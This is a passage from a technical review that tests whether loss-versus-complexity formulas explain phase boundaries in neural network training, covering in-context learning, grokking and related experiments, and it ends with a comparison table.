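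Elliott and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the rules of the game allow a rough calculation. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the first drop is about 0.14 and the second about 0.37, a ratio of 0.37. Taken literally, the formula implies that the mouse should have skipped the second phase here too. However, lowering the second phase's λ from 126 to about 110 would remove the conflict, and the estimates are not precise enough to rule that out. The ratio falls as either α or γ increases, so the formula correctly identifies the settings in which skipping was most likely.

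The formula does much worse on timing. For the move from the first phase to the second, Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps as

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

The fit has errors of at most about 9%, but it only describes the measured times and involves neither regret nor λ. At α = 0.5, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 increases the fitted time from 667 to 1,674 steps. The same change reduces the drop in regret by only about 12%, so if the difference in λ stays the same, the critical n/log n should rise by about 14%.

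For α, even the predicted direction is wrong. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the drop in regret by about 30%, because the second phase finds randomly placed cheese more often than the first. A larger drop should make the transition happen earlier, but the fitted time rises from 850 to 1,056 steps. Some of this discrepancy could arise because λ changes with α. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relation between their posterior and gradient descent as an open problem.

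## Fitting the trade-off when complexity cannot be derived: in-context learning

When we can't calculate a solution's complexity, we can still assume a form for the trade-off between loss and complexity and fit the unknown constants to trained networks. Researchers have done this for in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. They can write the competing solutions as exact rules for turning a prompt into a prediction, so the losses are easy to compute, but the complexities are hard to determine.

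### Memorising and generalising predictors

In a typical experiment, researchers draw D tasks at random and keep them fixed, where D is the task diversity. Each training sequence comes from one of these tasks, and the transformer has to predict the next item without a label for the task.

The simplest example comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and each sequence is a series of draws from one urn. Two predictors compete:

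- The memorising predictor knows the D urns. It uses the draws so far to work out how probable each urn is, then averages the urns' proportions with those probabilities as weights.
- The generalising predictor knows only the distribution that the urns came from. If every set of proportions was equally likely, it adds one to the count of each colour and predicts the resulting proportions.

Suppose there are two training urns, one 20% red and the other 80% red, and the prompt contains three red balls and one blue. The odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the second urn, so the memorising predictor gives a probability of 0.76 that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor gives 4/6, or 0.67. The memorising predictor does better on average if the sequence comes from one of the two urns. If it comes from a new urn that is half red, the generalising predictor's estimate approaches 50% as the prompt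 gets longer, while the memorising predictor's usually ends up near 20% or 80%.

Experiments of this kind have produced two main findings. The first is a task-diversity threshold, below which networks behave like the memorising predictor after a given amount of training, and above which they behave like the generalising one. The second is transient generalisation, in which a network trained at intermediate task diversity first learns to handle new tasks, then gradually loses the ability as it shifts towards memorising.

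Loss alone can't explain either finding, because the memorising predictor has the lower training loss at every finite D, although its advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows. As with the pentagon and the hexagon, something other than loss must favour the worse-fitting solution at first.

### A formula for the odds

Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a Bayesian learner that weighs the two predictors against each other. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

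η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

The transformer's prediction is then an average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one.

The first term is the evidence from the data. ΔL(D) is the generalising predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorising predictor's, and both losses follow from the predictors' definitions. An ideal Bayesian learner would multiply ΔL by the number of examples. Networks learn less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues use a smaller, effective number. They assume that the excess of a network's loss over its floor shrinks as A/N^α, so the excess summed over N steps is proportional to N^(1−α). The constant γ absorbs the remaining factors.

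N^(1−α) is a reasonable assumption about how fast evidence builds up, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The derivation gets the effective number of examples by dividing the total by the average loss of the predictor in question. Taken literally, this would make the evidence term vanish, because multiplying the result by that same loss gives the same value for both predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by treating γ as one constant for both predictors and every D.

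The second term comes from the prior, which favours simple solutions. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. A standard prior probability is 2^(−K). Wurgaft and colleagues use 2^(−K^β) instead, where β allows for the difference between how short a program is and how easily a transformer can implement it. In the formula, ΔK(D)^β stands for ln 2 times the difference between the two predictors' values of K^β.

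No algorithm can compute K exactly, so they estimate it by file compression. For each predictor, they bundle the Python code with any tables of numbers it needs, run four standard compression programs on the bundle and take the smallest compressed size. Only the memorising predictor's bundle grows with D, because it contains all D tasks.

The phase boundary is at η = 0. Solving for N gives the time at which generalisation fades:

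N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises N* because it lengthens the table and shrinks ΔL. With few tasks, a network passes N* almost immediately. With a moderate number, it generalises first and memorises later. With many, training ends before the network reaches N*, so generalisation appears permanent. The task-diversity threshold is the value of D at which N* equals the length of training, so longer training would raise the threshold.

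### How the fading time responds to the loss gap

For a numerical example, let α be 0.5. This exponent is illustrative, as are the other values: γ = 1, a complexity term of 10 and ΔL = 0.05. The fading time is

N* = (10/0.05)² = 40,000 steps.

If ΔL halves from 0.05 to 0.025, N* rises to 160,000. In a run of 100,000 steps, generalisation would fade with the larger ΔL but last to the end with the smaller one.

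In general, halving ΔL multiplies N* by 2^(1/(1−α)), which is 2 at α = 0 and about 10 at α = 0.7. The fading time is this sensitive because each additional training step counts for less than the one before. The free-energy formula is less sensitive to ΔL; in the earlier example, halving ΔL raises the critical sample size from 647 to about 1,457, a factor of 2.25.

As in the free-energy comparison, a larger complexity term makes the switch sharper, since the log odds can be rewritten as

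η = ΔK^β[(N/N*)^(1−α) − 1].

With a complexity term of 10, the weight on memorising rises from 9% at about 24,000 steps to 91% at about 61,000.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings: the urns; linear regression, in which the prompt contains noisy examples of a hidden linear rule; and classification, in which the prompt shows labeled items and the network must label one of them again. They varied D from 4 to 4,096, along with network width, prompt length and task dimension, which gave 72 maps of training time against task diversity.

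Each map contains 11 training runs and has its own fitted values of α, β and γ. The fit used 80% of the combinations of N and D and left out the other 20% for testing. The researchers also calculated a relative distance to locate a transformer between the two predictors. It is 0 if the transformer's outputs match those of the generalising predictor and 1 if they match those of the memorising one.

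| Setting | Match to the transformer's predictions | Correlation of fitted weight with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are impressive figures for three parameters per map. Fitting a separate weight at every point would take more than 900 parameters for many of the maps. Dropping any of the three parameters made the fit worse. But the held-out points belong to the same grid as the fitted ones, so they don't test whether the formula works far outside it.

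A harder test is the prediction that N* grows faster than linearly with D. To check it in the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. The measured fading times followed the predicted curve except at the last two points, where the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

This test used a gradually falling learning rate. At a constant rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula implies that they should eventually reach the memorising one. Lowering the rate brought the networks closer to the formula's predictions, but only under some conditions. In linear regression, this worked with a learning-rate warmup of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000.

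### Measuring complexity in the weights

The local learning coefficient λ describes the trained network itself, unlike file size, which describes a program. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used λ and the free-energy formula to explain the same two findings. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and trained one more network on a new task for every sequence. Each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones, so they could compare all the networks on the same task.

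After 150,000 steps, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like the generalising one, which here is ridge regression. Networks with 182 and 256 tasks ended up in between. For networks with 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose again during training. It was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

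Carroll and colleagues also followed how the networks' predictions changed during training. With few tasks, the predictions moved directly towards the memorising solution. As the number of tasks increased, they took a longer detour towards ridge regression first.

The estimates of λ partly support a trade-off. For networks that ended up memorising, λ rose with the number of tasks and crossed the value for ridge regression at about the number where transient generalisation began. With very few tasks, memorising therefore has both lower loss and lower complexity, so nothing favours generalising first. But λ levelled off above 32 tasks, even though a network that stores more tasks should be more complex. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate the memorising predictor.

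Their account remains qualitative for three reasons. First, λ is measured at a particular set of weights, and no trained network memorises above the threshold, so the memorising solution's λ cannot be measured there. Second, they assume that the smaller terms in the two free energies cancel. Third, they estimated λ at nβ = 30, much lower than the theory recommends, to keep the sampler stable across all the networks.

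The biggest gap is the missing conversion from training steps to examples. The networks processed 153.6 million sequences. If each counted as one example for a Bayesian learner, log n/n would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the formula would favour memorising even if it added 100 units of λ and lowered the loss by only 0.000012 per sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues make the conversion with the term γN^(1−α), but they get its constants from a fit.

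The free-energy formula also implies that memorising should eventually replace ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, yet networks trained on more tasks than the threshold never made that switch. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, weights that become harder to change, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, but reach no firm conclusion. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part.

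### A race between two circuits

In a rival explanation, the switch between the two solutions depends on how fast the network learns each one. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer on a version of the classification task. The attention head can copy an item's label from the prompt, or the feedforward layers can memorise the labels of all D items. The network switched from memorising to copying when D was about 10,000.

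In their model, the two circuits learn independently and the network adds up their outputs. They affect each other only through the loss. Once one circuit predicts the labels well, little error remains to train the other. The attention head therefore learns at a rate proportional to c, the average probability that the memorising circuit gives to the wrong label. This starts at ½ and falls towards 0. Copying emerges if

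T < 2∫c dt,

where the integral runs over the whole of training and T is the time that copying would take if the network memorised nothing.

Nguyen and Reddy derive that T is proportional to the prompt length C. They could not derive the integral, so they measured it in separate experiments and found that it grows as D^0.7. Setting the two sides equal gives a threshold

D* ∝ C^(1/0.7) = C^1.43.

The exponent in trained transformers was 1.41. This phase boundary comes from equating two learning times, without comparing the complexity of the final solutions.

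In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying fades only when weight decay is applied to the attention head. After the network learns to copy, it continues to memorise slowly, which reduces the error that keeps the attention head strong. Weight decay can then shrink the head until copying disappears. But Carroll and colleagues saw generalisation fade without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

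Later, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both a race and a capacity limit in the same network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from D Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without first learning to predict new chains well. With more, a generalising circuit formed first, at a time that did not depend on D, and memorising came later. The time before memorising took over grew roughly as (7,000 − D)^(−2), so halving the distance to 7,000 chains quadrupled it. Above that limit, they expect networks never to memorise, because the memorising circuit cannot store and retrieve so many chains.

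### Observations that separate the explanations

The cleanest test changes how fast one circuit learns without changing either final solution. Gibson and colleagues did this by reducing the gradient on a part of the attention that only the generalising circuit needed at that stage. The data, architecture and both predictors stayed the same, so ΔL and ΔK did too, yet the lower threshold roughly doubled. A race between the circuits predicts this shift, whereas the log-odds formula can fit it only if its constants are refitted.

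In a second experiment, they gave the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, and the threshold rose tenfold. They present this as further evidence for a race, because providing the identity speeds up memorising. This evidence is less decisive, though, because the network no longer has to infer the chain, which makes the memorising solution simpler as well as faster to learn. Both explanations therefore predict a higher threshold.

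Differences between random seeds are also evidence for a race near the lower threshold. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to it, and nearly all either learned to copy fairly early or never did. Small differences in the starting weights have a large effect on T, which can decide the race. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives every network with the same N and D the same mixture of predictors, whatever the seed, so it can describe the average of these networks but not individual runs.

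It is harder to settle whether there is a number of tasks above which a network never switches to memorising. In the trade-off formula, N* is finite whenever memorising has any advantage in loss, so enough training should always end generalisation. Gibson and colleagues instead claim that no amount of training is enough above a limit set by the network's capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks were still moving closer to memorising, relative to generalising, after 100,000 steps. This is evidence against a permanent threshold at those numbers of tasks, but not against a higher one.

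Changing the network's capacity would help show whether the limit comes from capacity or from a long fading time. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that removing one hidden layer from its final stage reduced the limit tenfold. If a larger network starts to memorise at a diversity where a smaller one never does, capacity is the better explanation. If the smaller one also memorises at that diversity after much longer training, the limit only reflected a long fading time.

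The two explanations can both be right, but about different boundaries. A race can determine which solution appears first, and memorising can later take over because it has lower loss. Complexity might also matter because complex solutions take longer to learn, in which case the trade-off formula would summarise the outcome of the race but not its mechanism.

### How much of the boundary is derived

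In the fitted formula, γ moves the whole boundary to earlier or later training times, α stretches it, and β changes how steeply it rises with D. A match at a single value of D would therefore be weak evidence, because γ alone could produce it. The evidence comes from the boundary's shape over many values of D and the sharpness of the change. The shape depends partly on ΔL(D), which is calculated, but the location is fitted.

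Measured complexity has less influence than the formula suggests, largely because the fitted exponent β shrinks large file sizes to a usable penalty. A table of 256 urns with eight colours, stored at 32 bits per number, takes up 65,536 bits before compression. With β = 1, the prior odds against memorising would be enormous, and Wurgaft and colleagues confirm that this penalises complexity far too heavily. With β = 0.2, an illustrative value, 65,536 bits shrink to about 9, and doubling the size of the table raises this by only 15%.

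The exponent also has to change with the network. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. This pattern might allow predictions for new widths, but it was itself found by fitting. For three classification maps, even refitting was not enough, because the two predictors' compressed files were about the same size at low D, although the transformers strongly tended to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the generalising predictor's code size by five, which amounts to a fourth fitted parameter. The estimates of λ at low diversity also show that memorising a few tasks can be simpler than generalising, which may be what the file sizes missed.

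The formula is also limited to the candidates it compares. At N = 0, it favours the generalising predictor, but an untrained network doesn't generalise, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. Two predictors are too few for Markov chains, where networks can memorise or generalise using the frequencies of either single states or pairs of states, which makes four candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the extension to be straightforward, but each new candidate needs its own loss and complexity, and the prior may need new constants.

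Simpler models can be analysed without the fit. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model of text with topics, where the in-context rule has K² parameters and K here is a size in the model. Estimating these parameters from n tokens adds an excess loss of K²/(2n) per token, with no constant to adjust. This is λ/n with λ equal to half the number of parameters, as in a regular model. The in-context solution appears once this excess loss falls below the rule's advantage over uniform guessing, and it lasts until the learner has enough data to identify the training topics. With K = 100 and a million tokens, the excess loss is 0.005 per token.

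*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives transient generalisation in models whose features stay fixed during training. These models cannot form new circuits, so generalisation can fade without competition between circuits. The derivation uses no fits to training curves, but it applies to fixed-feature models, whereas the transformers in these experiments learn new features.

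## Judging whether a boundary explains the mechanism

Some phase diagrams have no cost calculation behind them. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, drew one for small networks that learn to add. Each network has a trainable vector for every number, called its embedding. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the result to a decoder, a second network that outputs the answer. They varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, then sorted the runs by when their accuracy passed 90%:

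- Comprehension: training and held-out accuracy both pass within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- Grokking: both pass, but held-out accuracy is at least 1,000 steps later.
- Memorisation: only training accuracy passes.
- Confusion: neither passes.

On these maps, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that it comes from poorly tuned settings.

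The borders depend on the cut-offs. A run with a gap of 1,500 steps counts as grokking, but it would count as comprehension if the cut-off were 2,000 steps. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same four names but counts a run that generalises as comprehension if its held-out accuracy is at least 50% when its training accuracy reaches 95%. Its maps also change with the task. As the modulus of the arithmetic problem grows from 97 to 1,997, the memorisation cells disappear and comprehension becomes more common.

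Liu and colleagues did derive a boundary, but on a different axis, the fraction of all possible additions used for training. Suppose 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both training examples. They have the same answer, so if the decoder always gives different outputs for different inputs, the embeddings must satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. Each such pair adds an equation. With enough equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced on a line, and the network then also correctly answers additions that were not in its training set.

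For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a threshold at about 40% of the 55 possible additions. In trained networks, the time needed to form evenly spaced embeddings changed sharply at the same fraction. A rough count explains this figure. Ten one-dimensional embeddings give ten unknowns, but the position and scale of the line are free, so eight independent equations are enough. Forty per cent of 55 is 22 examples, which on average cover 13.7 of the 19 possible sums. Each example after the first with a given sum adds an equation, which gives an average of 22 − 13.7 = 8.3 equations.

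This calculation gives a boundary and a reason for it without comparing the loss or complexity of rival solutions. The four-phase map has only a verbal explanation, in which a fast decoder fits the examples before the embeddings become orderly. That explanation was not enough to predict what would happen in a transformer. There, some weight decay on the decoder sped up generalisation, contrary to the result in the small model. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the larger embeddings are responsible.

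### What an explanation adds

The philosopher Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a straight charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the strength of this field and also the field that would result from twisting the wire into a loop. The relevant changes are interventions, which alter one factor and can affect the outcome only through that factor.

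A measured map covers only the range of settings tested, but the equation count can also predict the threshold outside that range. For the numbers 0 to 99, it predicts a threshold well below 10%, because the number of possible additions grows much faster than the number of embeddings. This prediction can be tested by training networks on the larger task.

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that to explain how a system works, a model must describe the system's real parts and how they produce its behaviour. Correct predictions aren't enough, since Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. Craver also separates how-possibly models, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually models, which describe the one that does.

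By this standard, a formula that puts a phase boundary in the right place is a how-possibly model. To show more than that, we need evidence that the competing solutions exist inside the network and that their loss and complexity determine which one the network learns. Six tests can provide this evidence.

### Finding the candidates in the weights

A derived boundary compares particular solutions, so a trained network on either side of it should contain the solution predicted for that side. The attention student passes this test because the overlaps of its weights show whether it is positional or semantic. Linear networks also pass. Ladewig and colleagues distinguish these networks' solutions by rank, the number of independent directions that the network's overall matrix uses, and derive a separate transition for each direction.

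A theory fails the test if the weights do not change where the behaviour does, or if networks with the same behaviour work in different ways. The second failure cannot be detected from outputs alone. Wurgaft and colleagues see it as a strength that their formula predicts a transformer's outputs without access to its weights. This makes the formula widely usable, but it leaves open whether the memorising and generalising predictors exist as separate circuits. An output halfway between their predictions could come from a mixture of two circuits or from one circuit that computes the intermediate output directly.

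By Craver's criteria for real parts, independent methods should detect the same part, and changing the part should change the behaviour. For a network, this could mean finding a circuit in the weights, then removing it and checking that the network loses the ability that the theory attributes to the circuit.

### Checking the list of candidates

The list of candidate solutions must be complete near the boundary. Otherwise, some trained networks will reach a lower loss than any solution on the list, or their weights will match none of them. The list for the bias-free model with two features and one dimension was incomplete in this way.

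Leaving a solution out of the comparison doesn't change the boundary if that solution scores worse than the listed ones wherever they tie. This is why omitting the triangle of three features did not matter when the features were uniform. Numerical minimisation is a quick way to check for missing solutions, but only a theorem that covers every minimum gives a complete guarantee. Such theorems exist for linear networks with weight decay.

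### Fixing the boundary before the sweep

Researchers should predict the boundary from quantities they calculate or measure before they see where the networks switch. A formula fails this test if its constants need refitting whenever the conditions change. The formula for in-context learning fails because each map has its own fitted constants.

Many predictions fall between a calculation and a fit. For example, the predicted crossing between the pentagon and the hexagon uses exact losses and learning coefficients but rough constants. It helps to ask how far the observed boundary could have moved before the prediction counted as wrong.

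### Changing one cost

If loss and complexity determine which solution training reaches, changing either should move the boundary by an amount we can calculate. In the three-factor product, raising the target from 1 to 1.2 should move the boundary from a weight decay of 0.397 to 0.506, with no refitting. Ziyin and Ueda confirmed a prediction of this kind in an experiment with a different penalty.

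The explanation can fail because the boundary moves in the wrong direction, as it did for the mouse and the cheese, or because it moves even though the loss and complexity of the rival solutions stay the same, as it did when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one circuit.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, altered the training data to change which solution a network learns. Their transformers decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks that the numbers are equal. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, since only the nesting rule rejects them. In 100 networks trained on the original data, the average accuracy on those strings was 0.31,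 and most networks had learned the equal-count rule.

Because both rules have the same training loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ. Wang and Murfet measured how giving more weight to each training example would change λ for networks with either rule. They then generated two sets of extra strings, each meant to make one rule more complex:

- **Almost nested.** These strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. As intended, λ rose in networks with the nesting rule and hardly changed in the others. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned the equal-count rule, with an average accuracy of 0.004 on the omitted strings.
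- **Almost equal.** These strings have an extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and closing brackets are ahead for much of their length. They were meant to raise λ for the equal-count rule. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and fell further for the nesting rule. More networks learned the nesting rule, and average accuracy rose to 0.50.

The second result was the intended one, but it didn't come about in the planned way. Wang and Murfet discovered this only because they measured λ as well as the outcome. They suggest that the extra strings changed the data too much for a calculation based on very small changes to apply.

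Both experiments support a link between λ and the choice of rule, but they test only the direction of the effect. The new strings also change the gradients, so one rule may have become faster to learn as well as simpler. We would need an experiment like Gibson and colleagues', in which only the learning speed changes, to separate these explanations.

In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small language models while varying the weight given to tokens that continue a repeated pattern. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weights of two and four made them form earlier. This shows that the data control whether and when the circuit forms, but not that it forms because it has a better balance of loss and complexity than rival solutions.

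### Coexistence and hysteresis

At a first-order boundary, both solutions should be stable, and over a range that we can calculate, the outcome should depend on where training starts, as in the three-factor product. If networks switch at the same point from both directions even when training has little noise, that is evidence against the theory. At a second-order boundary, networks should switch at the same point from both directions, so hysteresis there would be evidence against the theory.

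In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested for coexistence in a linear network with two hidden layers. The data contained two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. At a weight decay of 0.32, networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. Networks that began in the state with only the stronger feature took about 5,500 passes to learn the other, and those that began with neither took more than 10,000 to learn both.

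The long delays are good evidence that several states can trap training, but the location of the boundary is less clear. For a feature of strength 0.8, the three-factor formula predicts that keeping and omitting the feature give the same total loss at a penalty strength of 0.4^(4/3), or about 0.295. At 0.32, the solution without the weaker feature should therefore have the lower total loss, but Ersoy and Wiesner describe the state with both features as the global minimum. The discrepancy may come from how they scale the penalty. The penalty in their printed loss is one third of the size implied by their equation for the critical points, and with that smaller scaling the tie moves to about 0.88.

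They also measured how escape times depend on noise. Smaller learning rates make training less noisy, and the logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate (R² = 0.991). A barrier crossing should produce this relationship, and measuring it is a more direct test than Lakkapragada's comparison of free energies before and after a transition.

The barrier's height matches less well. The fit gives 0.15, while the calculated barrier along the easiest path is about 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in a space of 170 weights. Their theory also gives the strength of the noise only up to a constant factor, so the slope alone cannot determine the barrier's height.

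### Sharpening with size

A boundary in a posterior should become sharper as the system grows, unlike one that comes from minimising a loss. Suppose two solutions' free energies differ by dg, where d is the size of the system and g is the difference per unit of size. One solution's share of the probability then rises from 10% to 90% as g goes from −2.2/d to 2.2/d, so doubling d halves the width of this range. If the width stops shrinking as d grows, the change is a crossover, however steep it looks at one size.

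Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this idea to transformers that learn addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the size and kept the architecture and optimiser fixed. Their order parameter m is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the network's hidden activity in its five highest-variance directions to the variance in all the others, so m rises when the representation concentrates on a few directions.

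They trained 50 networks at each combination of 13 primes, from 53 to 251, and 10 training fractions. A second set covered six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions. Bi and colleagues named four results that would have counted against a transition:

1. The curves of m against training fraction do not become steeper as p grows.
2. The crossing point described below drifts with p.
3. The variation between random seeds stops growing with p.
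4. The shared crossing disappears on the finer grid.

The quantity 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets are averages over seeds, describes the shape of the distribution of m across networks. At a transition, its curves for different sizes should all cross at the same training fraction. At a crossover, they should have no common crossing point. The curves met near 0.39 on the coarse grid and 0.42 on the fine one, and the spread of the crossing points fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

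The third test compared two formulas for the peak variation between seeds, one that grows as a power of p and one that levels off. The power law fitted better, by 11.4 units of the Akaike information criterion on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the fine one. If each prime contributes one point, its squared error was about 2.4 times smaller on the coarse grid and 16 times smaller on the fine one. The fine-grid result is convincing for these two formulas, but it rests on six primes and a single way of levelling off.

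The order of the transition is still unresolved. At the two largest primes, the quantity in the crossing test became negative, which is a possible sign of a first-order transition. But the networks did not split into two groups, which would be expected if two solutions coexisted. The network's width also stayed at 128, so its capacity might become the limiting factor at much larger p.

These results are strong evidence for a boundary, but Bi and colleagues measured its location instead of deriving it from the loss and complexity of rival solutions. A derivation would have to explain why the fraction stays near 0.4 while the number of training examples at that fraction grows more than fiftyfold.

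### What a successful derivation leaves out

Even a boundary that passes all six tests explains only why one solution is preferred to another. Craver makes a similar point about Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends when it enters glass. The law correctly predicts what happens when we change the angle of the beam, but it does not explain why light bends.

Apart from constants, the free-energy formula uses only two numbers for each solution, its loss and its λ. Two circuits with the same values would have the same boundary, even if they computed their answers in completely different ways. In the toy model of superposition, we know how the pentagon and the hexagon work from their explicit weights, which Chen and colleagues already had before they calculated the loss and derived the boundary.

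Leaving out detail can still be the right choice. Craver considers Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse incomplete because it does not describe the molecular machinery. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that they omitted this machinery deliberately, and that the model therefore explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the result of many small events. The order parameters of the attention model similarly explain which solution has the lower loss without tracking a thousand separate weights, and adding those weights would not improve that explanation.

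We also learn little about how training builds a solution by comparing final costs. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a stage in which a network forms its generalising circuit while its training performance stays roughly constant, and a later stage in which it removes the weights it used for memorising. We cannot infer the order or length of these stages from the costs of the finished circuits. We also cannot tell from those costs whether training can move from one solution to another, as shown by the training runs that never turned a pentagon into a hexagon.

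### The main cases compared

In the table, "open" means that there is no clear result yet, and a dash means that the test does not apply.

| Case | Found in the weights | List complete | Fixed in advance | Moves with costs | Coexistence | Sharpens with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-phase grokking map | no | no list | no | open | open | open |
| Two features in one dimension | yes | not without biases | yes | roughly | open | – |
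| Weight decay in linear networks | yes | yes, by proof | partly | yes | yes | – |
| Critical dataset size in grokking | partly | two assumed | no | yes | partly | open |
| Positional and semantic attention | yes | partly | yes | open | yes | partly |
| Pentagon and hexagon, by sampling | yes | partly | roughly | open | yes | open |
| Mouse and cheese | no | three observed | no | no | open | open |
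| In-context memorising and generalising | no | two assumed | partly | partly | open | open |
| Two rules for brackets | no | two assumed | direction only | partly | yes | open |
| Finite-size test of grokking | partly | no list | no | open | not seen | yes |
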